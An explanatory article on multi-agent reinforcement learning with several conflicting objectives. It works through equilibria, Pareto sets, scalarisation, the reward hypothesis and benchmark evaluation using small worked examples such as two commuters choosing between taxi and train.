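# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with several conflicting objectives and constraints

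## Agents, rewards and conflicting objectives

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent may be a robot, a trading program or the controller of a traffic light. After each action, the agent receives a reward, usually a single number, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time.

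Many of the problems people would like such systems to solve cannot be scored with a single number. A power company can buy cheap energy that harms the environment or cleaner energy that costs more. This example comes from *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey whose classification of the field later work has adopted. *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* (Rădulescu, 2024) adds medical treatment, which should work well and have few side effects, and pandemic policy, which balances deaths and illness against economic cost and social wellbeing. Each of these quantities is an objective, and usually more than one party has a stake in the outcome. Engineers tend to simplify such problems before any learning starts. Two common shortcuts, according to *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), are fixing a trade-off among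 the objectives in advance and giving every decision to one central agent.

### From one agent to several

In the single-agent case, the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Researchers compare policies by their discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. (With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.) Since both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the agent maximises the expected discounted return, or value. It typically isn't given the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance, so it has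 to learn by trial and error.

A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process to two or more agents that act simultaneously. The transition probabilities and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' actions. An agent's value therefore depends on the joint policy, of which it controls only its own part. This makes learning harder in at least two ways. First, the other agents are also learning, so the environment each agent faces keeps changing, a problem known as non-stationarity. Second, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and ten have about 60 million.

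Agents learn to help or hinder each other depending on their reward functions. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish three cases. In a cooperative game, every agent has the same reward function, as when a set of controllers schedules electricity generators for one grid. In a competitive game, one agent's win is another's loss, as in backgammon or Go. A mixed game places no restriction on the rewards. Robot football is mixed because players cooperate with their teammates and compete against the other team.

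Designers must also decide what information to share, and when. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts methods into three types. Some use a central controller throughout, which assumes fast, free and perfect communication. Others never pool information. The most common type, centralised training with decentralised execution, pools information only during training. In a typical design, a learned function called the critic uses the full state and all agents' actions to estimate how good a situation is, while each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations. The critic is discarded after training.

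A central critic helps assign credit to individual agents. If all agents receive one team reward, an agent that contributes nothing is still rewarded when its teammates do well. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) describes this "lazy agent" problem and one remedy, COMA. This method compares the value of the team's actions with a baseline in which one agent's action varies while the others' stay fixed, and the difference measures that agent's contribution. Other methods use the extra information differently, for instance by combining the agents' separate values into a team value, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training as a design principle rather than a single algorithm.

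### Stable play

In a cooperative game with one number per step, it is easy to state what a solution is (finding it is another matter): the joint policy with the highest value. When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for everybody. The standard substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write πᵢ for agent i's policy and π₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if

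Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′ open to it.

Sometimes an equilibrium requires randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who anticipates it, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing each option with probability one third. Game theorists call a randomised choice a mixed strategy and a definite choice a pure one. John Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, sketch how the result extends to Markov games of fixed length. They solve the one-shot game in each state at the last step, then work backwards, adding the value of what follows to each step's immediate rewards. The resulting equilibria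 are product policies, in which each agent randomises independently. A correlated policy links the agents' random choices, for example through a shared coin toss.

An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a poor outcome. A game can have several equilibria, some worse than others for every agent, and the definition includes no criterion for choosing among them.

### Rewards with several components

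A Markov game with vector rewards differs from an ordinary Markov game only in that each agent's reward function returns d numbers, one per objective, instead of a single number. Each agent's value is therefore a vector of d expected discounted returns. The game reduces to a multi-objective Markov decision process when there is only one agent, and to an ordinary Markov game when d = 1.

When rewards are vectors instead of single numbers, some outcomes can't be ranked, because one may be better on one objective and worse on another. Pareto dominance still ranks some pairs. A vector u dominates a vector v if uⱼ ≥ vⱼ on every objective j and uⱼ > vⱼ on at least one. For example, a journey that is cheaper than another and no slower dominates it. If the cheaper journey is slower, neither dominates, and choosing between them requires somebody to decide how much the time is worth.

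A utility function turns a vector of outcomes into one number expressing someone's preferences. The simplest is a weighted sum with non-negative weights that add up to one. Once every agent's utility function is known, applying it to that agent's payoff vectors turns a one-shot game with vector payoffs into an ordinary game with single-number payoffs. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) calls this the "trade-off game".

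Each agent's undominated policies cannot be worked out separately and then combined. Lin and colleagues explain why with two traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. Each controller trades throughput against fairness across its queues, and cars leaving one junction join the queues at the other. Whether a controller can raise its throughput without reducing fairness therefore depends on the other controller's signal plan. Pareto dominance alone compares an agent's policies with the other agents held fixed, while a Nash equilibrium needs a single number by which to judge a change of policy. A game with vector rewards needs a solution concept that combines elements of both.

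### Two commuters

Rădulescu and colleagues give a small game in which all of this can be worked out by hand. Two commuters, X and Y, make the same trip, and each chooses between taxi and train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes. If both take a taxi, they share the fare and pay 10 each. The train costs 5 per person and takes 30 minutes. Cost and time are both to be minimised, so the rewards are negative, with cost listed first and time second.

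| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes the taxi** | X (−10, −10), Y (−10, −10) | X (−20, −10), Y (−5, −30) |
| **X takes the train** | X (−5, −30), Y (−20, −10) | X (−5, −30), Y (−5, −30) |

Pareto dominance does little to determine which option a commuter should choose here. A shared taxi dominates a taxi alone, but whether the taxi is shared is up to the other commuter. Whatever Y chooses, X has a faster, more expensive option and a slower, cheaper one, and neither dominates the other.

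Each commuter puts weight w on cost and 1 − w on time. The taxi always saves 20 minutes compared with the train, and it costs 5 more if the other commuter also takes it or 15 more if not. If the other commuter takes the taxi, the taxi is the better choice when 20(1 − w) > 5w, that is, when w < 0.8. If the other commuter takes the train, the taxi is better when 20(1 − w) > 15w, that is, when w < 4/7 (about 0.57). When both commuters have the same weight, these thresholds give three ranges of w, each with a different kind of game. The table shows one weight from each range.

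| Weight on cost | Shared taxi | Taxi alone | Train | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | −15 | −17.5 | both take the taxi |
| 2/3 | −10 | −16.7 | −13.3 | both taxi, or both train |
| 0.9 | −10 | −19 | −7.5 | both take the train |

Below 4/7, the taxi is dominant, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other commuter does. Above 0.8, the train is dominant. Dominance here compares actions, unlike Pareto dominance, which compares outcomes.

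When w is between 4/7 and 0.8, each commuter must guess what the other will do. Each does best by matching the other, so "both taxi" and "both train" are both equilibria. Both commuters prefer the shared taxi, but the train is safer because its cost and duration do not depend on anyone else. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each commuter takes the taxi with probability 3.5 − 2/w. At w = 2/3 this probability is 1/2, and each commuter earns −13.3 on average, which is no better than taking the train and clearly worse than sharing the taxi.

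The fares and timetable stayed the same throughout, so the weights alone determined whether the commuters faced a game with one obvious answer or a coordination problem with two.

Different weights bring in winners and losers. Suppose X has w = 0.5 and Y has w = 0.9. X takes the taxi, Y takes the train, and X pays the full fare of 20. Now let Y's weight on cost fall to 0.7. X will be in the taxi regardless, so Y joins, and X's fare drops to 10. X is better off because of a change in somebody else's preferences. (With a weighted sum it makes no difference whether a commuter judges each trip or the monthly average, though with other utility functions it can. A spending cap that the commuter must respect would be a constraint and not a further objective.)

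### Two kinds of conflict

This game has two kinds of conflict. Cost and time are conflicting objectives, and X would have to trade one against the other even if Y stayed at home. The agents also conflict with each other, because X, at w = 0.5, would like to share the taxi and Y, at w = 0.9, would rather take the train.

Conflict between agents and conflict between objectives can each occur without the other. Chess players have a single objective each and are entirely opposed. A company's delivery robots may have to balance speed against energy use without any conflict between the robots. Agents whose interests don't conflict can still fail to coordinate. In the middle range of the commuting game, for example, two commuters with the same weight of 2/3 can end up on the train although both prefer the shared taxi.

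The two shortcuts that Felten and colleagues describe each remove only one kind of conflict. Fixing the weights gives every commuter a definite ranking of outcomes, but X and Y may still rank them differently. Having one controller book both journeys removes the strategic problem, but the controller must still decide how many minutes a unit of money is worth for each commuter.

A multi-agent problem can be written as a multi-objective one by putting the agents' rewards in one vector and treating each agent's welfare as an objective of the group. Rădulescu and colleagues allow for this but point out that it assumes the agents can care about one another's rewards and can agree on how to divide them. Self-interested agents need not do either.

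### Who receives the reward, and who judges it

The survey classifies problems by whether all agents receive the same reward vector (a team reward) or each receives its own (individual rewards), and by whose preferences count. Under team utility, all agents serve one interest. Under individual utility, each serves its own, and under social choice, somebody looks for the outcome that is best for the agents overall. Rădulescu and colleagues regard five of the six combinations as realistic.

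| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | players in one football team | friends choosing a holiday together | traffic control that weighs pollution and fair waiting times |
| **Individual reward** | not realistic | commuters, each with a fare and a journey time | an auction that weighs the qualities of the winning bid and fair payments |

The football team is the simplest case and by far the most common in the research. In principle, one can replace the whole team with a single imaginary agent that picks everybody's actions, so the theory for one agent with several objectives applies unchanged. This is difficult in practice because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players.

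The friends on holiday all get the same hotel, with the same price, distance to the beach, expected hours of sun and number of museums nearby. They disagree about which hotel to choose because one cares about museums and another about the beach. But because these facts are the same for everyone, they can all rule out a hotel that costs more than another, is further from the beach, gets less sun and has no more museums nearby.

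When agents have individual rewards, they may no longer agree on which joint policies to discard. If X rides alone in the taxi and Y takes the train, the outcome is Pareto-dominated for X, because a shared taxi would be just as fast and half the price, but not for Y, because no outcome in the game costs Y less than the train. Rădulescu and colleagues judge problems of this kind considerably harder because of such disagreements.

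The same reasoning explains the empty cell. Suppose X and Y have the same utility function, with w = 0.5. On that day X's utility is −15 and Y's is −17.5, because their reward vectors differ. The agents may therefore still prefer different outcomes, so the survey classifies this case as individual utility.

Whether a problem is one of individual utility or social choice depends partly on whose decision is being studied. Drivers choosing routes by travel time and price face a problem of individual utility. A road authority setting tolls so that those drivers' choices produce good traffic overall faces a problem of social choice. The authority also has to find out what the drivers want, which they may find hard to put into numbers or have reason to misstate.

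Researchers have studied some settings in the table more than others. In 2024, Rădulescu found little work on individual rewards where the agents' utility functions are unknown, and described even defining a solution in that setting as an open challenge.

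## Why a single score is the default, and when it is enough

Rădulescu and colleagues observed in 2019 that most multi-agent systems optimise a single objective even when the problem has several. There are practical reasons for this, and also a theoretical argument in its favour.

### Algorithms, benchmarks and rankings

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, depends on having a single number. For each state and action, the agent keeps an estimate Q of the return that will follow. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state. If the estimates are vectors, there may be no best action. The agent then cannot update its estimate without a rule for comparing vectors, and the usual convergence proofs assume that it is comparing numbers.

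A weighted sum reduces several rewards to a single score. MOMAland, a software library by Felten and colleagues, includes code that replaces each reward vector with a weighted sum so that existing multi-agent algorithms can run on it. Most benchmarks don't need this step because their rewards are already single numbers. MOMAland, released in 2024, was the first public collection of standard test problems with several agents and vector rewards. It extends PettingZoo, a library with single-number rewards that appeared three years earlier.

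Single numbers also make it easy to rank methods. A method that learns several trade-offs produces a set of policies, and two such sets may have no natural order, since each can be better for different trade-offs. Felten and colleagues warn that any formula that reduces a set to one number introduces a bias.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveys the metrics used in 75 papers on cooperative learning published between 2016 and 2022. Half of the papers reported a win rate, 31.3% a return and 14.6% a reward. In 19 of the 29 environments, researchers used only one type of metric. Win rates are common partly because 37 of the papers used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights another team. Gorsane and colleagues propose that researchers always report the return, together with the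 environment's own metric, such as the win rate. They argue that when agents share a reward there is only one return to track, so statistical tools from single-agent research fit the cooperative case exactly.

Later work also mostly uses a single score. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes team return as the common objective in collaborative domains, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) scores algorithms by average return. For teams of language-model agents, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that almost all benchmarks in domains such as coding and web browsing report only task success.

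But a single score doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft results for QMIX and VDN, two methods that combine the agents' separate values into a team value. QMIX did better across all 14 maps. On six of them (two easy, two medium and two hard, a common spread in the literature), the two methods performed equally well, and VDN learned from less experience. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. StarCraft was still by far the most popular environment, and many researchers still reported no measure of uncertainty.

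Policies with equal scores can also behave differently. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a test environment in which agents choose among tasks spread across a map. If several agents pick the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others wait for a step. Across a range of learning methods, Cardei and colleagues found policies with nearly identical returns but substantially different coordination. When they added an explicit penalty for picking the same task, the agents coordinated differently, but the task return hardly changed.

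Some newer benchmarks measure more than a single score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a team-combat benchmark, can record 11,192 values per game, including which priest healed which ally. But the agents maximise the reward they receive, so the extra measurements affect behaviour only if somebody uses them to change the reward or choose a different policy.

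### The trade-off inside PistonBall

In PistonBall, a row of pistons, each controlled by one agent, moves a ball towards a wall. The reward in the original game is a fixed weighted combination of three components, which Felten and colleagues separated into objectives:

- a shared reward for progress, equal to 100 times the distance the ball moved towards the wall in that step, divided by its starting distance from the wall
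- a local reward of half the distance the ball moved, which only the pistons underneath it receive
- a penalty of 0.1 per step for every agent until the ball reaches the wall

The three objectives mostly agree, since a ball that rolls quickly to the wall does well on all of them. But adding them up still determines how much of one makes up for a loss in another. If progress and time have equal weight, moving the ball 1% of its journey is worth the same as saving ten steps.

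Suppose that a careful policy always gets the ball to the wall in 400 steps. A fast policy needs only 100 steps in three games out of four, but in the fourth it leaves the ball stuck halfway until the game ends at step 500. Without the local reward and discounting, the careful policy scores 100 − 40 = 60. The fast policy scores 90 when it succeeds and 50 − 50 = 0 when it fails, or 67.5 on average. Halving the time penalty to 0.05 reverses the ranking, with the careful policy scoring 80 and the fast one 77.5. The average returns alone don't show how the score weighs progress against time, or that the fast policy sometimes fails.

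The local reward could also create conflict between agents. Felten and colleagues point out that a piston might push the ball so that it bounces back and earns the piston another reward, although they have not seen this happen.

### What the single score assumes

Rădulescu and colleagues give three conditions that justify adding up the objectives before training. Some function must capture the user's exact preferences over every possible outcome, the designer must know that function in advance, and a computer must be able to solve the resulting single-objective problem with a realistic amount of time and memory. If one score is to guide a whole group of agents, it must also be true that only one party's preferences count or that all the parties agree.

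### Can one number express a goal?

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew and colleagues show in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021) that the four meant reward as a single number. Silver and his co-authors held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They therefore regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases and preferred single-number reward as the more general method.

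Vamplew and colleagues contest that preference. Generality can also be an argument for vector rewards, since a single number is a vector of length one, and so every problem that uses a single-number reward is also a vector-reward problem. Whether every vector-reward problem can be expressed with a single number depends on what counts as a goal.

If the goal is to follow one particular policy, with one prescribed action in each state, a single number always suffices. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the reward can be +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. A single number can fail when the goal is slightly more complex. For example, an agent might pass through two states in turn, with the same two actions available in each, and have to take a different action in the second state than in the first, in either order. Suppose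 the rewards for the two actions are x₁ and x₂ in the first state and y₁ and y₂ in the second. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so if the acceptable policies earn equal rewards, at least one unacceptable policy must earn at least as much as each of them. The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on the previous action.

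Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, who discuss a counterexample of this kind, worked out exactly which goals a single number can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Finding them impossible to compare is not allowed.
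- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

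Preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step t, and a discount γ(t), such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is step t followed by history h, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

The first four axioms come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they already guarantee a single number for each complete history. But the agent might have to remember everything that had happened in order to compute its reward. The fifth axiom guarantees a reward that depends on the latest step alone. (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had similarly found that an ordinary undiscounted sum of rewards is enough only if preferences meet a further condition, additivity.)

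Risk aversion shows the difference. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer ranks policies by the average total reward minus λ times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if λ is greater than 2. An agent that has forgotten the first reward cannot do this. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom and fix it by including the earlier reward in the state.

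They also reply to the objection that a single number cannot capture several objectives, using the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. They accept a 2022 proof that vector rewards can express strictly more goals than single numbers can, but observe that the additional goals all violate at least one axiom. For instance, suppose the designer thinks that no gain in punctuality could justify any risk of a crash. This designer prefers a safe, punctual trip to a safe, late one, and prefers either to a crash. But the designer also prefers the late trip to any lottery between the punctual trip and a crash, however small the chance of a crash, which violates continuity. (A limit on an average cost can violate both continuity and independence.) The theorem does not show that this designer is unreasonable, since one can just as well conclude that continuity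 is the wrong requirement for safety.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions completeness, pointing out that a single reward excludes goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the five axioms settle the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but objects that evolution produces a kind of goal-directed behaviour the hypothesis was never designed to capture. Incomparable values are less of an obstacle for an engineer than they may seem, because the taxi has to act anyway, but the score that determines its action then reflects a choice the user never made.

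The first premise therefore holds for a single party whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but it establishes only that a suitable number exists. That number need not be a weighted sum of the objectives, and the user may be unable to say what it is.

### Knowing the trade-off in time

Rădulescu and colleagues adopt three scenarios from earlier work on single agents. The scenarios differ in what the designer knows about the user's utility function and when the designer knows it.

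In the unknown-weights scenario, the right weights become known too late to use in training. The objectives might be goods that a company trades on an open market, at prices that change during training. Suppose one plan for running a set of generators costs 100 and emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while another costs 130 and emits 4. The second plan saves 6 tonnes for an extra 30, so it is better when the price of emissions is above 5 per tonne. If the price is 3 when training starts and 8 when it ends, agents trained on a single score based on the starting price will have learned the wrong plan.

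In the decision-support scenario, nobody writes down the utility function. A patient with a serious illness wants a good chance of being cured and few side effects, but would find it very hard to say in advance how they would trade one for the other in every hypothetical case, and easier to choose between a few actual treatments.

In both scenarios the learner should produce a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. The company then uses the latest prices to choose a policy from the set, and the patient picks an option. A designer could instead guess the weights, train the agents, look at the result and try again. That may be adequate when training takes little compute and the first guess is close, but each correction requires another training run.

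In the known-weights scenario, the designer knows the exact utility function before training starts and can scalarise in advance if the problem remains tractable.

### Keeping the problem tractable

With a weighted sum, tractability is not an issue. If w is the vector of weights, then

w · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[w·r₀ + γ(w·r₁) + γ²(w·r₂) + …].

Weighting the average return therefore gives the same result as weighting each reward when it arrives. The agents need no extra memory, and the states and actions remain the same.

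Other utility functions can make the problem much larger. Suppose the two commuters from the previous section travel on 20 days each month, and X hardly minds spending up to 200 a month but strongly minds spending more. How bad another taxi fare is for X then depends on how much X has already spent, so the state has to include running totals. Each day has four possible outcomes (both take the taxi, both take the train, only X takes the taxi, or only the other commuter does). Over 20 days these can occur in 1,771 different combinations, each with a different set of totals for cost and time, so a game with a single state becomes one with 1,771 possible states at the end of the month. With three commuters there are eight outcomes a day and 888,030 combinations.

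This kind of growth is why Rădulescu and colleagues warn that a non-linear utility function typically makes scalarising in advance intractable. Running totals help only if the commuter judges each month separately, not if the commuter applies a non-linear function to the average over many months. In the latter case, some games have no Nash equilibrium.

### Several users

Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of an online role-playing game in which teammates receive the same rewards from a quest but value them differently. Suppose a quest brings experience points and gear. Player 1 weights experience at 0.9 and gear at 0.1, while player 2 weights them at 0.2 and 0.8.

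| Quest | Experience | Gear | Utility for player 1 | Utility for player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100 | 20 | 92 | 36 | 128 |
| Castle | 20 | 100 | 28 | 84 | 112 |
| Harbour | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 124 |

Each player has a single score that works, but the team doesn't have one yet. Maximising the sum of the utilities selects the forest, while maximising the worse-off player's utility selects the harbour. Somebody has to choose between these rules, because even precise knowledge of both players' weights doesn't determine which one to use.

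The players may also have a reason to lie. If the team adds up utilities and player 2 claims to care only about gear, player 2's reported utilities become 20, 100 and 62. The sums are then 112, 128 and 124, so the team goes to the castle. The exaggeration raises player 2's true utility from 36 to 84. Felten and colleagues note that an agent may benefit from hiding its preferences when agents serve different users, and that agents may gain an advantage by modelling one another's utility functions. With one user, or a team that shares a utility function, both the agent and the user benefit from being open.

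If the designer knows every player's weights, they can give each player a separate score instead of a common one and look for an equilibrium, as in the commuting game.

### When a single score loses nothing

A single score is most clearly enough when one party, or a group in full agreement, values outcomes by a weighted sum of the objectives, and the weights are known to the designer before training and stay fixed while the agents are in use. Scalarising each reward with these weights then does not change which joint policy is best. A weighted sum can miss some undominated outcomes, but none that this party or group would have preferred.

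A single score is also enough when one joint policy is at least as good as every other on all objectives. The designer doesn't need to know the right weights in this case, because any positive weights will select that policy or one with identical values. If a user judges each episode by a non-linear function, a single score still works as long as the agents can track the running totals and the problem remains small enough to solve with those totals included. If several users have different weights and the designer knows them all, one score per agent preserves everything that matters to them, but one score for the whole group does not.

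A single score is enough when the user has only one objective. Win rate is sufficient for someone who cares only about winning at StarCraft, but not for someone who also cares how many units survive. A single score can also combine several objectives if the user accepts how it weighs them. The original PistonBall reward, for example, sets a fixed trade-off between progress and time, and a user who wanted a different trade-off would have to change the reward weights and train the pistons again.

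## Trade-offs within a team: Pareto sets, weighted sums and how they are scored

Offering the user a choice of joint policies prepared in advance requires deciding which policies are worth keeping. This is easiest for a team that shares one reward vector and one utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that even if the utility function is unknown during training, all the agents will pursue the same one once they are in use.

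Suppose a company's delivery robots have three deterministic joint policies, in which each robot takes one fixed action in each state. Higher values are better on both objectives.

| Joint policy | Speed | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 1 |
| Frugal | 1 | 4 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 |

### Which policies to keep

The Pareto set contains every joint policy that no other joint policy dominates, and the Pareto front contains the value vectors of those policies. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably. All three of the robots' policies are in the Pareto set. The middle policy saves more energy than the fast one and is faster than the frugal one, so neither dominates it. In practice, users can choose a trade-off from the front. In an example from Felten and colleagues, drones surround a target, and the choices range from tight formations, which surround the target well but risk collisions,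 to looser and safer ones.

In *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) call a policy undominated if it is best under at least one utility function the user might have. A coverage set needs only one best policy for each such function, so it can leave out one of two equally good policies.

The set therefore depends on what the designer knows about the user. Often the designer knows only that the user prefers more of any objective if the others stay the same. The right target is then a Pareto coverage set, which has one policy for each vector on the Pareto front. It must include the middle policy because some users may judge a policy mainly by its weaker objective. For example, if utility is the lower of the two values, the middle policy has a utility of 2 and the others have a utility of 1.

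If the designer knows that the user applies a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights, a smaller set is enough. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on energy, the robots' policies score as follows:

- fast: 4w + (1 − w) = 1 + 3w
- frugal: w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w
- middle: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2

The fast and frugal scores always add up to 5, so the higher of the two is at least 2.5. The middle policy always scores 2, so no weighted sum selects it, and the convex coverage set contains only the fast and frugal policies.

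The middle policy beats the fast one when w is below 1/3 and the frugal one when w is above 2/3, but there is no weight at which it beats both. Comparing policies in pairs would miss this. In *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015) therefore use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for a weight at which a policy beats all the others at once. If there is no such weight, they discard the policy.

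### Tossing a shared coin

Now suppose that the company tosses a coin every morning. On heads all the robots follow the fast policy, and on tails they all follow the frugal one. The average outcome is

½(4, 1) + ½(1, 4) = (2.5, 2.5),

which dominates (2, 2). The same thing happens in general. If a policy loses under every weighted sum, some mixture of the winning policies dominates it. When a team may randomise and the user cares about average outcomes, a convex coverage set is therefore enough even for users with non-linear utility functions, because they can mix its members.

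The robots have to share one coin, because if each tossed its own, they would sometimes follow different policies. The company also never gets (2.5, 2.5) on any single day, so the coin doesn't help if it needs at least 2 on both objectives every day. Randomising can be unacceptable for other reasons too. Hayes and colleagues mention patients, who would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and a dam, where no average could justify a policy with some chance of flooding the town below.

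The company could get the same average without a coin by alternating fast and frugal days. The robots would then need to know what they did the day before, so a policy that depends only on the current state might not be able to do this. For this reason, the guide's recommendations for deterministic policies include policies with memory:

| What the designer knows about the utility function | If the team must not randomise | If the team may randomise |
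|---|---|---|
| It is a weighted sum with unknown weights | Convex coverage set | Convex coverage set |
| It increases with every objective | Pareto coverage set, including policies with memory | Convex coverage set and mixtures of its members |

These recommendations are for users who judge average outcomes. Many researchers have computed the Pareto front in every case. Hayes and colleagues object that the front is often too large to compute, and that much of the effort may go into policies the user would never choose.

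### Chebyshev scalarisation

Even when policies can be randomised, a weighted sum gives the user little control over which trade-off they get. The robots do best with the frugal policy every day if w is below 0.5, and with the fast policy every day if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two scores 2.5, so a learning algorithm may return any of them. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that weighted sums with positive weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be stochastic, but they consider this lack of control a serious drawback.

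Evenly spread weights may not produce evenly spread policies either. Hayes and colleagues trained deterministic controllers for a simulated dam to balance flood risk against unmet water demand. They repeated the training 30 times with different random weights, and the vast majority of results clustered around a single trade-off.

The usual alternative is Chebyshev scalarisation. For each objective, it takes the gap between the policy's value and the best value that any policy achieves, and multiplies this gap by a weight. The team then makes the largest weighted gap as small as possible. In the version used by Qiu and colleagues, it minimises

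maxᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the policy's value on objective i, Vᵢ* is the highest achievable value on that objective alone, λᵢ is the weight and ι is a very small positive number.

For the robots, the highest achievable value on each objective is 4. With equal weights, and ignoring ι, the largest weighted gap is 1.5 for the fast and frugal policies and 1 for the middle policy, so the formula selects the middle policy, as it does for any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6. If the robots can share a biased coin, the best mixture uses the fast policy with a probability equal to the weight on speed. A weight of 0.7 therefore means fast deliveries on 70% of days, whereas a weighted sum with the same weight would choose the fast policy every day.

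To get this control, the team must know or learn the best achievable value of each objective, which means solving an extra single-objective problem for each one. The maximum is also hard to optimise directly because it has kinks, and it can't be calculated by adding up scores step by step.

The formula can also return a policy that is only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every objective. Suppose the robots had a fourth policy worth (2, 3). It would dominate the middle policy, but with equal weights both have a largest gap of 1, so the formula scores them equally. Qiu and colleagues also analyse a smoothed version that takes all the gaps into account and would rank (2, 3) higher.

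Qiu and colleagues give algorithms for a single agent that need on the order of 1/ε² rounds of exploration to get within ε of the best Chebyshev score, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. One of the algorithms explores the environment only once and can then compute a policy for any weights. But they all work only with stochastic policies. The deterministic case remains open in their work, which is unfortunate because that is where weighted sums miss some policies altogether.

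Chebyshev scalarisation is best seen as a way to reach every part of the Pareto front. It describes what a user wants only if the user cares about the largest weighted gap. A company that can put a price on energy should use a weighted sum.

### Scoring a set of policies

Since two sets of policies may have no natural order, researchers compare them with indicators, each of which turns a set into one number. Felten and colleagues use three:

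- Cardinality is the number of value vectors in the set.
- Hypervolume is the size of the region between a pessimistic reference point and the vectors in the set. With two objectives, it is an area.
- Expected utility is what users with different weights get on average if each chooses the best policy in the set for them. As a formula, it is the average of max w·v over random weights w, where the maximum is over the vectors v in the set.

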